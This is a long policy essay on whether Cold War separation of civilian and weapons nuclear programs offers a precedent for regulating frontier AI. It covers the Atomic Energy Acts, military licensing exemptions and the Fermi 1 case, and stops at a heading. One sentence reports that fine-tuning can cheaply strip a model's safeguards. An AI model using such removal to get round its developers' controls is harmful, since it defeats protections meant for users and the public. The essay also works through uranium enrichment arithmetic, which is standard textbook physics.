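# Separate civilian and weapons programs in the Cold War, and whether frontier AI can be divided the same way

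## The argument and the terms it uses

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A government that regulates it has to decide whether the same rules should apply to a power company and a weapons plant, or to a satellite operator and a missile force. The United States faced that decision over nuclear energy and rockets during the Cold War, its rivalry with the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. It now faces a similar decision over frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Businesses and armed forces both use them.

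People arguing over AI law now cite the Cold War record as a precedent. Opponents of safety rules often appeal to competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same reasoning in government and company statements and rejects it. On the other side, The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) points to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private firms under federal oversight. The article credits the act with helping the United States lead in both commercial and military nuclear technology, which would mean that a country can regulate a technology while racing to develop it.

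An obvious objection is that the 1954 Act's success may reveal little about what happens when rules fall on race-critical work, meaning the activity on which a state believes its standing against a rival depends. The Act put power companies under license, while warheads came from government plants that the licensing rules did not cover. In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq compares today's AI race to an imagined Cold War buildup in which private laboratories competed to build nuclear weapons.

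Academic writing on the nuclear precedent for AI has mostly not focused on the separation of civilian and weapons programs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One group of them treats the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, as a possible model for overseeing AI developers, and Hatz finds that group quite optimistic. Her summary of it covers risk thresholds, audits, liability and incident reporting, but doesn't mention the plants outside the NRC's authority.

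### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. The United States was in a serious race with the Soviet Union. This is a historical claim and few people dispute it. Evidence that American officials privately thought their standing did not depend on warheads and missiles would count against it.

2. During that race the United States put civilian reactors and space activities under binding law. This too is historical. The existence of the laws is easy to establish, but their force is another matter. If regulators waved applications through, the rules cost nobody much, and their survival needs no special explanation.

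3. Weapons work was institutionally separate and exempt. An exemption is a legal provision that puts an activity outside rules that would otherwise apply. The historical record would undercut this premise if licensed civilian plants supplied the weapons program, or if other laws bound the weapons plants just as tightly.

4. The rules therefore cost the race little, which is partly why officials and legislators tolerated them. Here the argument turns causal, and it makes two claims. One fails if civilian rules delayed warheads or missiles. The other can fail even if the cost was low, because Congress may have accepted the rules for unrelated reasons, such as public fear of accidents or investors' wish for settled law. The most damaging find would be a case in which the government accepted binding outside rules on race-critical work itself.

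5. With frontier AI, the commercial model is itself the race-critical product. This is a claim about technology and about who builds it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models that firms built in 2023, against two from governments, and they find no capability or "mode" that separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. The premise would fail if armed forces came to rely on models that only they could use, or if military advantage turned out to depend far more on weapons, data and organization than on having the best model.

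6. So nobody can assume that AI rules will enjoy the same tolerance. This is an inference from the other five, and a modest one: it takes away a precedent without showing that AI rules would lose a race. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* holds that the effect of safety work on the race is too small to matter, and that even its direction is uncertain. If that is right, a government could bind the race-critical product directly and lose little, with no separation at all.

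The argument depends most on its causal step, which is also the hardest to test. Hatz cites two standard warnings about this kind of history, that it offers no direct counterfactuals and that the nuclear age is a single case. Adding the space program provides a second technology, but with the same country and the same rival. Variation within the record allows a partial test. If rules were tolerated because they imposed little burden, they should have met more resistance, or produced more exemptions, wherever civilian and military work were closely connected.

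The argument also applies only to some AI regulation. A Hoover Institution paper separates regulation of AI's domestic applications, which it calls broadly feasible and already under way, from regulation of the development of more capable systems. Only the second kind affects the race-critical product, because it governs how a developer builds and tests its best model rather than, for example, how a bank screens loan applicants.

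Some critics reject the comparison entirely. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, because AI is a general-purpose technology. That criticism weakens proposals to copy nuclear institutions, but it weakens this argument much less, because the argument rests on a difference between the two technologies. Hatz also makes the general point that we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy will not transfer.

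### Five places to draw the line

Separation means keeping civilian and military work apart so that rules on one need not apply to the other. A government can do this in several ways, and the United States has used each of them.

- By institution: reactor law requires a license of any "person", a term that leaves out the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons plants, and its contractors, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) explains.
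- By site: nine government reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, supplied the weapons complex with its nuclear material, an example the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sets against commercial plants, which need an NRC license.
- By material: power reactors can run on uranium that nobody has enriched to bomb grade, which Klyman and Piliero treat as a hard line between peaceful and military use.
- By product: by the 1970s long-range missiles stood in hardened underground silos while space launchers used open pads, a contrast that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace in detail.
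- By use: a reactor whose main mission is military can operate under the defense department's authority, while one that mainly sells power to the public needs an NRC license, according to the law firm Orrick's *Beyond the NRC* (2026).

These lines often coincide. Hanford was a separate site under a separate institution making a distinct material. With AI they may not, because one company can train one model in one place and sell it to a bank and an army. That leaves only the line by use, which the law can draw with a purpose exemption. Such an exemption depends on what a product is used for, regardless of who made it or where. Its weakness is that a law on how developers build a model takes effect before the model has any user, so an exemption for military use relieves the armed forces only of rules about use.

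### When military and civilian uses look alike

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe give the fullest account of how dual-use technologies differ, as part of explaining why states manage to limit some weapons by treaty and not others. They argue that a treaty has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but the inspections that provide it may expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Two properties of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

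Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian development paths diverge, its patterns of deployment, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version into a weapon. When distinguishability is low, one side can pass off prohibited military work as civilian, and the other side needs closer inspection to detect it.

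Integration is how far a technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and military organizations. Vaynman and Volpe measure it by range of uses and marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread. They score the civilian and military sides separately. High integration makes inspection dangerous because an inspector who looks at one drone factory to check one limit may learn how a country makes all its drones.

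Combining the two properties gives four situations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Few technical obstacles to a treaty. Examples: rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often manage without them. Examples: warships, aircraft |
| Low distinguishability | States need intrusive inspections and can usually bear them. Example: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": states need inspections they cannot accept. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites after 1970 |

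To test the scheme, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They then split technologies whose properties changed over time into separate episodes, for a total of 29. In *Dual Use Deception*, they grade 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

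That score somewhat overstates the support for the theory. The dead zone contains only five episodes. One is biotechnology, where states did sign a treaty but left out any means of verifying it. Another is motor vehicles, where Vaynman and Volpe report no agreements and no record of states considering one, unlike for cyber weapons, drones and satellites. States may never have wanted a treaty on motor vehicles, so the lack of one is weak evidence for the theory. The theory also holds other influences equal, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate.

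The histories of single technologies are more persuasive than the count because they show the outcome changing as the technology changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles had been moved into silos, while the launchers had grown larger and stayed at well-known sites, so American intelligence could tell them apart. The two governments then agreed to limit missiles in the SALT talks without on-site inspection.

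Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify by purpose. Early ones did few things, and observers could usually work out what each was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban nuclear weapons in orbit without a verification clause, since American officials trusted their own intelligence to detect a violation. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, between 1978 and 1989, produced no agreement. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle banned. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal too much about American uses of space.

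The sources disagree about nuclear technology, the most important case here. Klyman and Piliero see a sharp distinction between civil and military programs, while Vaynman and Volpe rate the two as hard to distinguish. The evidence favors Vaynman and Volpe, at least for producing fissile material. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and an American intelligence estimate of 1963 found the early stages of a plutonium weapons program "scarcely distinguishable" from a peaceful one. But reactors, weapons and the plants that supply them are separate from the rest of a country's industry. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this separation made inspection tolerable, because a foreign inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft.

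If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the American separation of civilian and military nuclear technology was largely the work of law and organization, not physics. The separation was feasible because nuclear technology had low integration, meaning that few activities depended on it, so a government could isolate the military part. In that case, the argument about AI should compare how integrated the two technologies are, rather than assume that nuclear technology came in separate civilian and military forms and AI does not.

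### Where AI falls

The discussion of AI uses four more terms. Training is the process of producing a model by running large amounts of data through specialized chips and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers. Those numbers are the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much cheaper, that adapts an existing model to a task or changes its behavior. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to prevent harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output.

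Vaynman and Volpe exclude technologies that only enable or improve weapons, so AI is not among their 24 cases. They do score some related technologies, and rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They predict that AI itself would fall in the dead zone, because telling a military system from a civilian one would require access to its inner workings, and states would refuse that access for fear of what else it would reveal. For such technologies, they advise states to agree on limits to behavior rather than capabilities.

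Other work supports the low score for distinguishability. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that broadly capable models lower the cost of converting a civilian system to military use, which in Vaynman and Volpe's terms means fast conversion. Klyman and Piliero add that fine-tuning can strip a model's safeguards easily and cheaply. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a large training cluster is a visible industrial installation that needs a lot of power and cooling, so an outsider may well detect it. But the same cluster can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so detecting it does not establish its purpose.

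Vaynman and Volpe have since softened the prediction slightly. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, they still place AI in the dead zone, but they argue that governments and companies could choose to make military systems recognizable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. They cite rockets as a precedent, because decisions about silos and launch pads created a difference between military and civilian ones.

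### From treaties to domestic law

This theory concerns agreements between states, while the argument about AI rules concerns a state's own laws. Inspectors from a rival power are potential spies, but a domestic regulator works for the same government as the army, can compel answers, and can employ people with security clearances. A legislature can also exempt a weapons plant by naming its owner, no matter how closely the plant resembles a civilian one. A state may therefore be able to regulate a technology at home even if that technology falls in the dead zone for treaties.

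Applying the framework to domestic rules requires two more assumptions. The first is that distinguishability matters because officials and courts must recognize military activity to exempt it, which is difficult only where the exemption depends on use or product. The second is that integration matters because of the burden that civilian rules place on military work, rather than because of espionage. When one product serves both markets, a rule that delays the civilian version also delays the military one. Domestic rules still carry some risk of disclosure, since license applications and public hearings can expose technical details to rivals.

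The argument's boldest assumption is that a government will resist safety rules on its own race-critical work much as it resists foreign inspectors. It may not, because outside safety rules might give it more reliable equipment and fewer accidents, whereas letting a rival inspect a weapons plant can only help the rival. Vaynman and Volpe's treaty cases cannot settle this question, which requires evidence of what governments did when their own laws might have applied to military work.

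## The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. They gave their answer in March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. No country had a civilian nuclear industry yet, so the consultants had to work out from the physics and engineering how far peaceful work differed from weapons work.

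### One path for most of the way

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 found little difference between peaceful and military atomic work until late in the process, and called the two "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent." Both start with uranium ore, and both need either a plant that enriches uranium or a reactor that turns some of it into plutonium. A country that promised to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes could therefore still own nearly everything it needed to build a bomb.

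Barnard and colleagues first tried to solve this with inspection but gave up. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, and the consultants doubted that anyone so qualified would want a job that was only policing. Above all, inspectors would have to judge how a government meant to use a plant it was allowed to run.

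The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority own every uranium mine, every enrichment plant and every reactor built to make plutonium. If a government then opened its own mine, that alone would be a violation, and nobody would have to establish what the uranium was for.

That scheme needed a list of what the authority would own. Anyone who wants a bomb has to get the raw material, produce enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and make it into a weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if its plant could carry out any one of those steps, either as built or after "subtle alterations." By that standard, even uranium mining was dangerous, along with enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. They considered radioactive tracers for medicine and science safe, as well as small research reactors and, with some hesitation,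 large power reactors if the fuel was "denatured."

Denaturing means mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, a form with the same chemistry but a different atomic weight. The mixture still works in a reactor but is hard to make into a bomb, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

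Some readers took this to mean that denatured fuel was harmless. In April, twelve scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, corrected them in a statement released by the State Department and now filed as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a country starting from nothing would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, while a country that already had the plants would need only months. Certain materials could still be used in a bomb after denaturing, though the bomb would be weaker. The signatories, who included Oppenheimer, still expected denaturing to help, but only as part of a wider system of control.

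The safe activities also depended on the dangerous ones, because safe reactors would run on denatured fuel made in dangerous reactors. Barnard and colleagues calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay inside the international monopoly. They also warned that new techniques would change the boundary between safe and dangerous activities, so the authority would have to keep redrawing it.

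### Enrichment and time in the reactor

Enrichment is one of two physical measures that distinguish civilian from military material. It is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel at 3% to 5%, while bomb designers want about 90%. A U.S. Code provision on medical isotopes defines uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more.

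The gap between 4% and 90% looks wide, but most of the effort comes before 4%. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units. An enrichment plant splits its feed (mass F) into an enriched product (P) and depleted waste called tails (W). If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, the masses follow from counting atoms:

F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W), and W = F − P

The separative work S is then:

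S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

The function V gives each stream a value according to how far its mixture is from half and half. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails of 0.3%, the plant needs about 218 kilograms of feed and leaves 217 kilograms of tails. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Using unrounded values, S = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

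Now suppose the plant pauses along the way. The same formula gives the work already done at each point:

| Enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Material needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140 | 218 kg | 0 |
| 4% (power reactor fuel) | 24 | 27 kg | 143 units (74%) |
| 20% (legal threshold) | 4 | 4.6 kg | 177 units (92%) |
| 90% (weapons) | 0.1 | 1 kg | 193 units (100%) |

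Enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and the second column shows that most of it is gone by the time the uranium reaches 4%, which explains the result. The shares apply when the later stages return their leftovers to the start of the process as natural uranium. If the operator instead strips those leftovers down to 0.3%, the share at 4% falls from about three quarters to about two thirds. The table leaves out the time needed to reconnect the machines for higher enrichment and the chance that someone would notice.

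The other measure is how long fuel stays in a reactor. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239, which is good bomb material. If the fuel stays in, some of that plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early. Weapons programs therefore remove fuel after weeks or months and keep plutonium-240 below about 7% of the plutonium. Utilities leave fuel in for several years to get the energy out, so its plutonium-240 share usually passes 20%.

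A long stay in the reactor in effect denatures the plutonium, but nothing in the physics prevents a utility from removing its fuel early. The utility would lose money, and at most American power reactors it would have to shut the reactor down, which outsiders could notice.

Klyman and Piliero draw a hard line at enrichment. This physical distinction holds for reactor fuel, which cannot explode like a bomb, but not for the plant that enriched it or the reactor that burns it. Much of the separation between civilian and weapons programs therefore had to come from rules about who could own and run the plants and reactors.

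### The monopoly of 1946

The Soviet Union did not accept the version of the consultants' plan that the United States presented at the United Nations, and both countries continued their national programs. Meanwhile, Congress was deciding how to control atomic energy at home, through a bill that was already pending when the consultants reported. Like the consultants' plan, the bill relied on ownership, but by the U.S. government instead of an international authority.

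The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made up of five civilians appointed by the president. The AEC became the sole owner of every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned the material itself, including any that private laboratories lawfully produced. It could lend small amounts for research or medicine, but never enough for one borrower to build a weapon. The AEC could also make bombs, but only with the president's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

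The 1946 act allowed civilian licenses, but Congress restricted them so tightly that private nuclear power was impossible in practice. Before licensing any industrial use, the AEC had to report to Congress, through the president, on the social, economic and international effects of that use, then wait 90 days. Except for research, no license could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, even as a byproduct. Ordinary uranium fuel always makes some plutonium, so this clause alone ruled out the obvious designs for a private power station.

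The 1946 Act's secrecy rules also excluded engineers, because "restricted data" covered the use of fissionable material to generate power as well as weapons and bomb material. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, but only if a jury recommended it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker 2000) describes hearings in 1953 at which company spokesmen told Congress that industry could make progress only if lawmakers eased the limits on technical information.

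Private companies still worked within the monopoly, because the AEC could hire them to run its plants. Congress required their contracts to provide for frequent inspections and compliance with the AEC's safety rules. The weapons plants therefore had safety rules from the start, but the agency that wrote and enforced them also needed the plants' output. This arrangement, called self-regulation, lasted at the weapons plants long after civilian reactors had a separate regulator.

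### Licenses for private reactors

In 1954 Congress opened atomic energy to private firms, largely because of the Soviet Union. According to Walker, a former NRC historian, the urgency came mostly from fear of falling behind other nations in peaceful atomic technology. Nobody thought the country urgently needed nuclear electricity. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of electricity would drift toward the Soviet side if it won.

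Officials saw civilian reactors as part of the race with the Soviet Union, yet Congress required licenses for them. This complicates the claim that the civilian rules did little to slow the race because they fell outside it. But the stakes officials described were prestige, scientific leadership and the loyalty of other countries, not the military balance. Congress also took care that the rules would not hinder the country's efforts to compete.

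The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, in which the U.S. Congress rewrote the earlier law, contains the licensing system in three main sections:

- Section 101 forbids any person to build, own or operate a reactor or a plant that makes bomb material without a license from the AEC.
- Section 103 covers commercial plants. An applicant must be equipped to meet the AEC's safety standards, agree to do so, and hand over such technical information as the AEC decides it needs. A license can run for up to 40 years. The AEC must refuse one that it considers harmful to national security or public health, and it cannot license a foreign-controlled company.
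- Section 104 covers medical treatment, research and plants meant to demonstrate that a design has commercial value. Here Congress told the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would let it meet its duties on safety and defense.

That last instruction affected power stations as well as laboratories. At first the AEC could issue commercial licenses only after a written finding that a type of reactor had practical value, so the early industry could build power stations under section 104, the lighter provision. Congress dropped the test in 1970 but, according to the U.S. Code, left power reactors that already had a section 104 license under that section. The statute's wording does not show how demanding the AEC was in practice.

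The government kept ownership of nuclear fuel for another decade. Congress declared it essential to defense that the United States hold title to all "special nuclear material," the new legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. A utility could own its reactor but had to borrow the fuel from the AEC, which also made the country's nuclear weapons. To attract builders, the AEC offered to waive its usual charge for the fuel for seven years. Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964, when it passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act.

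### What the licensing rules left out

The exemption for weapons work rests on several provisions. Section 101's license requirement applies to any "person," which Congress defined to include every "Government agency other than the Commission." The AEC therefore did not need a license from itself. When Congress split up the AEC in 1974, the weapons plants went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy (DOE). The current rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also exclude DOE from the definition of "person," except for certain facilities that Congress placed under NRC authority in 1974.

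The definition of "person" includes corporations, so on its own it would have left the AEC's contractors needing licenses. Section 110, as it appears in the U.S. Code, lets them process special nuclear material, or build or run a facility, without a license if they do so "under contract with and for the account of the Commission."

The 1954 Act counts government agencies, including the Army, as "persons," so the armed forces needed their own exemption, which section 91 provides. The 1946 Act had let the president authorize the forces to acquire atomic weapons. In 1954 Congress added reactors "for military purposes," and section 110 confirms that neither the Defense Department nor its contractors need a license for them. Section 91 does not let the military make its own bomb material, beyond what a reactor produces incidentally, because Congress kept that work with the AEC.

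The Code of Federal Regulations applies these exclusions in *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* (10 CFR 50.11). It lets a DOE prime contractor build or run a reactor or a material plant without a license if the work takes place at a site the government owns or controls, if it is part of developing, making, storing or testing atomic weapons, or if the reactor is in a government vehicle or vessel. A contractor making warhead parts in its own factory can therefore qualify because of the work's purpose. Other government contractors can also be exempt, but only if the NRC finds adequate assurance that the work poses no undue risk to the public.

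The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Persons using special nuclear material* also lets the same prime contractors hold plutonium or enriched uranium without a license for the same kinds of work. A warhead plant can therefore operate without an NRC license for either its equipment or its material.

Weapons work was exempt on paper, but it is less clear that it was institutionally separate, at least before 1974. The AEC made weapons, promoted private nuclear power and protected the public from it. Walker calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" and finds that the AEC put its military and promotional duties ahead of regulation. For twenty years, the same commissioners oversaw both weapons and civilian work, although the two were separate activities.

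In 1946 Congress gave the government control of nearly all atomic energy work, and in 1954 it opened one part to private companies under license. It did not start with a general safety law and then exempt weapons from it. By 1954 the weapons plants had run for years under the AEC's own rules, so the new Act placed no new burden on them that the AEC would have had to fight. This fits the claim that Congress tolerated civilian rules because they did not hinder the arms race, but it does not prove it, since Congress may simply have left a working arrangement alone.

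The act put defense ahead of the general welfare if the two conflicted. In its opening declaration, Congress made the general welfare subject "at all times to the paramount objective" of serving the common defense. The U.S. Code also still has a section on suspending licenses during war or a national emergency.

### A utility's reactor and the Army's

Suppose that in 1960 a utility and the Army each wanted to build a small power reactor of the same design.

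The utility had to apply to the AEC for a construction permit, with a safety analysis that described the site, specifications, safety features and plan of operation. Walker explains that the AEC's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the application before the commissioners decided. The commissioners could allow construction to begin before every technical question had an answer, provided they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. Once the utility had built the plant, it needed another license to load fuel and start up.

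Outsiders could follow much of the reactor licensing process and take part in it. In 1957 Congress began requiring the AEC to hold a public hearing before deciding on a construction permit and to publish the reactor safety reports. Under section 189 of the 1954 Act, anyone whose interests the license might affect could ask for a hearing, join the case as a party, and later challenge the decision in federal court. A town next to the site or a labor union could have its own experts testify before the hearing board.

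The Army's reactors needed the AEC's approval but not a license, so neighbors had no licensing hearing to join. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes the Army Nuclear Power Program, which the Army Corps of Engineers and the AEC set up in 1954 to power remote bases. The program built and ran eight reactors between 1957 and 1976. For each one, the operator sent the AEC a Hazard Summary Report. The AEC reviewed it internally and gave administrative approval without public disclosure, on national security grounds.

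The AEC approved both reactors in 1960, but the Army's approval involved no published review, no outside parties and no license whose terms a court could examine. Ponangi and Lutz conclude that the AEC permitted the Army reactors but did not formally regulate them. That seems a fair description of the law, but it doesn't show how demanding the internal reviewers were. Their brief mentions no case in which the AEC rejected a Hazard Summary Report or demanded changes. In 1961, an accident at one of the eight Army reactors, in Idaho, killed three operators.

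After 1974 the two routes also led to different agencies. A utility now applies to the NRC, which by law takes no direction from any other part of the government and publishes its safety evaluations, environmental statements and decisions. The Army can issue permits for its own reactors, as it does for the Fast Burst Reactor at White Sands Missile Range. It plans to do the same, with technical help from DOE, for Janus, a program of new reactors for bases that it announced in October 2025. The National Environmental Policy Act has narrowed the difference somewhat. Since 1970 it has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and the Defense Department took public comments on an environmental statement for Project Pele, its mobile reactor. Objectors can challenge such a study in court, but a reactor run under the military's own authority still has no license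 for them to contest.

The exemption is optional, and the armed forces do not always use it. A research reactor at the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute has an NRC license, and the Air Force chose NRC licensing for a small reactor at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. Neither reactor is critical to an arms race. These cases show that a military organization will accept an outside regulator when it has time to wait for approval, but they are weak evidence of what it would accept for a warhead plant.

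The two routes have recently begun to overlap. Some of the planned base reactors may also supply the public grid, which Ponangi and Lutz say raises new questions for the NRC and the Defense Department. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up its review of any design that DOE or the Defense Department has already tested, and to look only at risks those agencies have not addressed. A company can therefore take a reactor through the exempt route first, then apply for a civilian license with part of the safety review already done.

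## How strict the civilian reactor rules were, 1954 to 1980

The 1954 Act required licenses but left most of the detail to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so the requirement could look strict and still be easy to satisfy. Congress seems to have given safety little thought. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early reactor regulation, find little discussion of public safety in the Act's legislative record and little attempt to define the dangers. The drafters copied the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, the law on broadcasting and telephones.

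AEC officials worried more about regulating too much than too little. Early in 1955 Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, told his colleagues he feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

The AEC extended this attitude even to plutonium and enriched uranium, where private industry came closest to weapons. The staff's first draft of rules for privately held material required double-entry accounts, measurements of every shipment and physical inventories. Commissioners thought this too exacting, so the staff took the detailed rules out. The staff preferred to rely on the companies' self-interest. Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of civilian licensing, argued that companies would guard the material because it was worth more than gold, and he did not mind if they kept their records "on the back of an envelope." Lewis Strauss, the AEC's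 chairman, objected that an enemy might secretly collect enough for a weapon.

### Two-step licensing and the safeguards committee

In the 1954 Act, Congress required a construction permit and then an operating license, again following the Communications Act. Most early designs were unfinished when companies applied, so the AEC wrote rules that let it issue a conditional permit and leave some safety questions open until the licensing step. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told Congress in 1956 that the agency would probably have to do this for every demonstration power reactor for the next few years. A company would then have spent millions of dollars by the time the AEC made its final safety decision, so a refusal would be very costly.

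Much of the technical judgment came from the outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. It grew out of a committee that the AEC had set up in 1947, under the physicist Edward Teller, to review the government's own reactors. Teller recalled that friends called his group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention." The group asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. If the members could then think of a worse one, they judged the analysis inadequate.

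The AEC had few reviewers of its own. According to Mazuzan and Walker, when the hazards staff joined Price's division in 1955, it consisted of an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries, though it had 14 professionals a year later. The AEC therefore depended heavily on the advisory committee, but the commissioners could overrule it.

### Fermi 1

The first serious test of this system came in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a design that converts uranium-238 into plutonium at least as fast as it consumes its original fuel. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

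Engineers had little experience with such reactors, and some of it was worrying. A safe reactor loses power as it heats up, but the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had tended to gain power under certain conditions. In November 1955 its core partly melted during a test.

On June 6, 1956, the advisory committee wrote to Fields that there was too little information to be sure the Lake Erie reactor could run "without public hazard." The committee knew of no facts showing the reactor was unsafe there, but it wanted a larger program of experiments and could not say whether even that would settle the questions before the company's planned start-up. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the detailed review, added that new technology always produced surprises, including some in "matters of apparently trivial detail." Some members wanted a full prototype at a remote site first.

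The public learned of the warning by accident. In late June a House subcommittee pressed Strauss on the slow progress of private nuclear power. He replied that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Thomas Murray, another commissioner, read out the safety committee's conclusions to support a request for research money.

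Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, asked for the full report. The AEC provided it only on condition that the Joint Committee keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee sent it back. AEC officials argued that publishing internal advice would make advisers less candid. They also refused a request from the governor of Michigan and did not release the report until October.

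Meanwhile the company promised to carry out many of the tests the experts wanted, and Price's staff recommended approval. The commissioners voted three to one for a permit, with Murray against. The AEC issued it on August 4, adding the word "conditional" for emphasis. Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important program. The advisory committee's chairman told its members the outcome was "temporarily a happy solution," and did not feel that the AEC had ignored his group.

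Three labor unions then demanded a hearing, and their case lasted five years while construction went on. An appeals court sided with them, but in June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the AEC could wait until the operating license to make its definitive safety finding. In dissent, Justice William Douglas warned that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the fuel melted. This was much the kind of small surprise that Brooks had predicted. The accident did not harm the public.

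The early rules seem to have been a light burden, judging by Fermi 1. The company received its permit about seven months after applying, despite the experts' doubts, and never had to stop building. But the case led Congress to tighten the procedure. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee in 1956, wrote the amendments that in 1957 required public hearings and published safety reports and made the advisory committee a statutory body. The AEC opposed all three changes.

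Anderson secured the new procedures by attaching them to a bill that the AEC badly wanted. Private insurers would cover about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, far more than they offered any other industry but possibly much less than a disaster would cost. The bill, which became the Price–Anderson Act in August 1957, added $500 million of government cover. General Electric had told Congress that without such a law it would stop work on a large reactor it was building near Chicago. Walker writes that the AEC accepted the procedures to avoid endangering or delaying the insurance.

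### The race for civilian power

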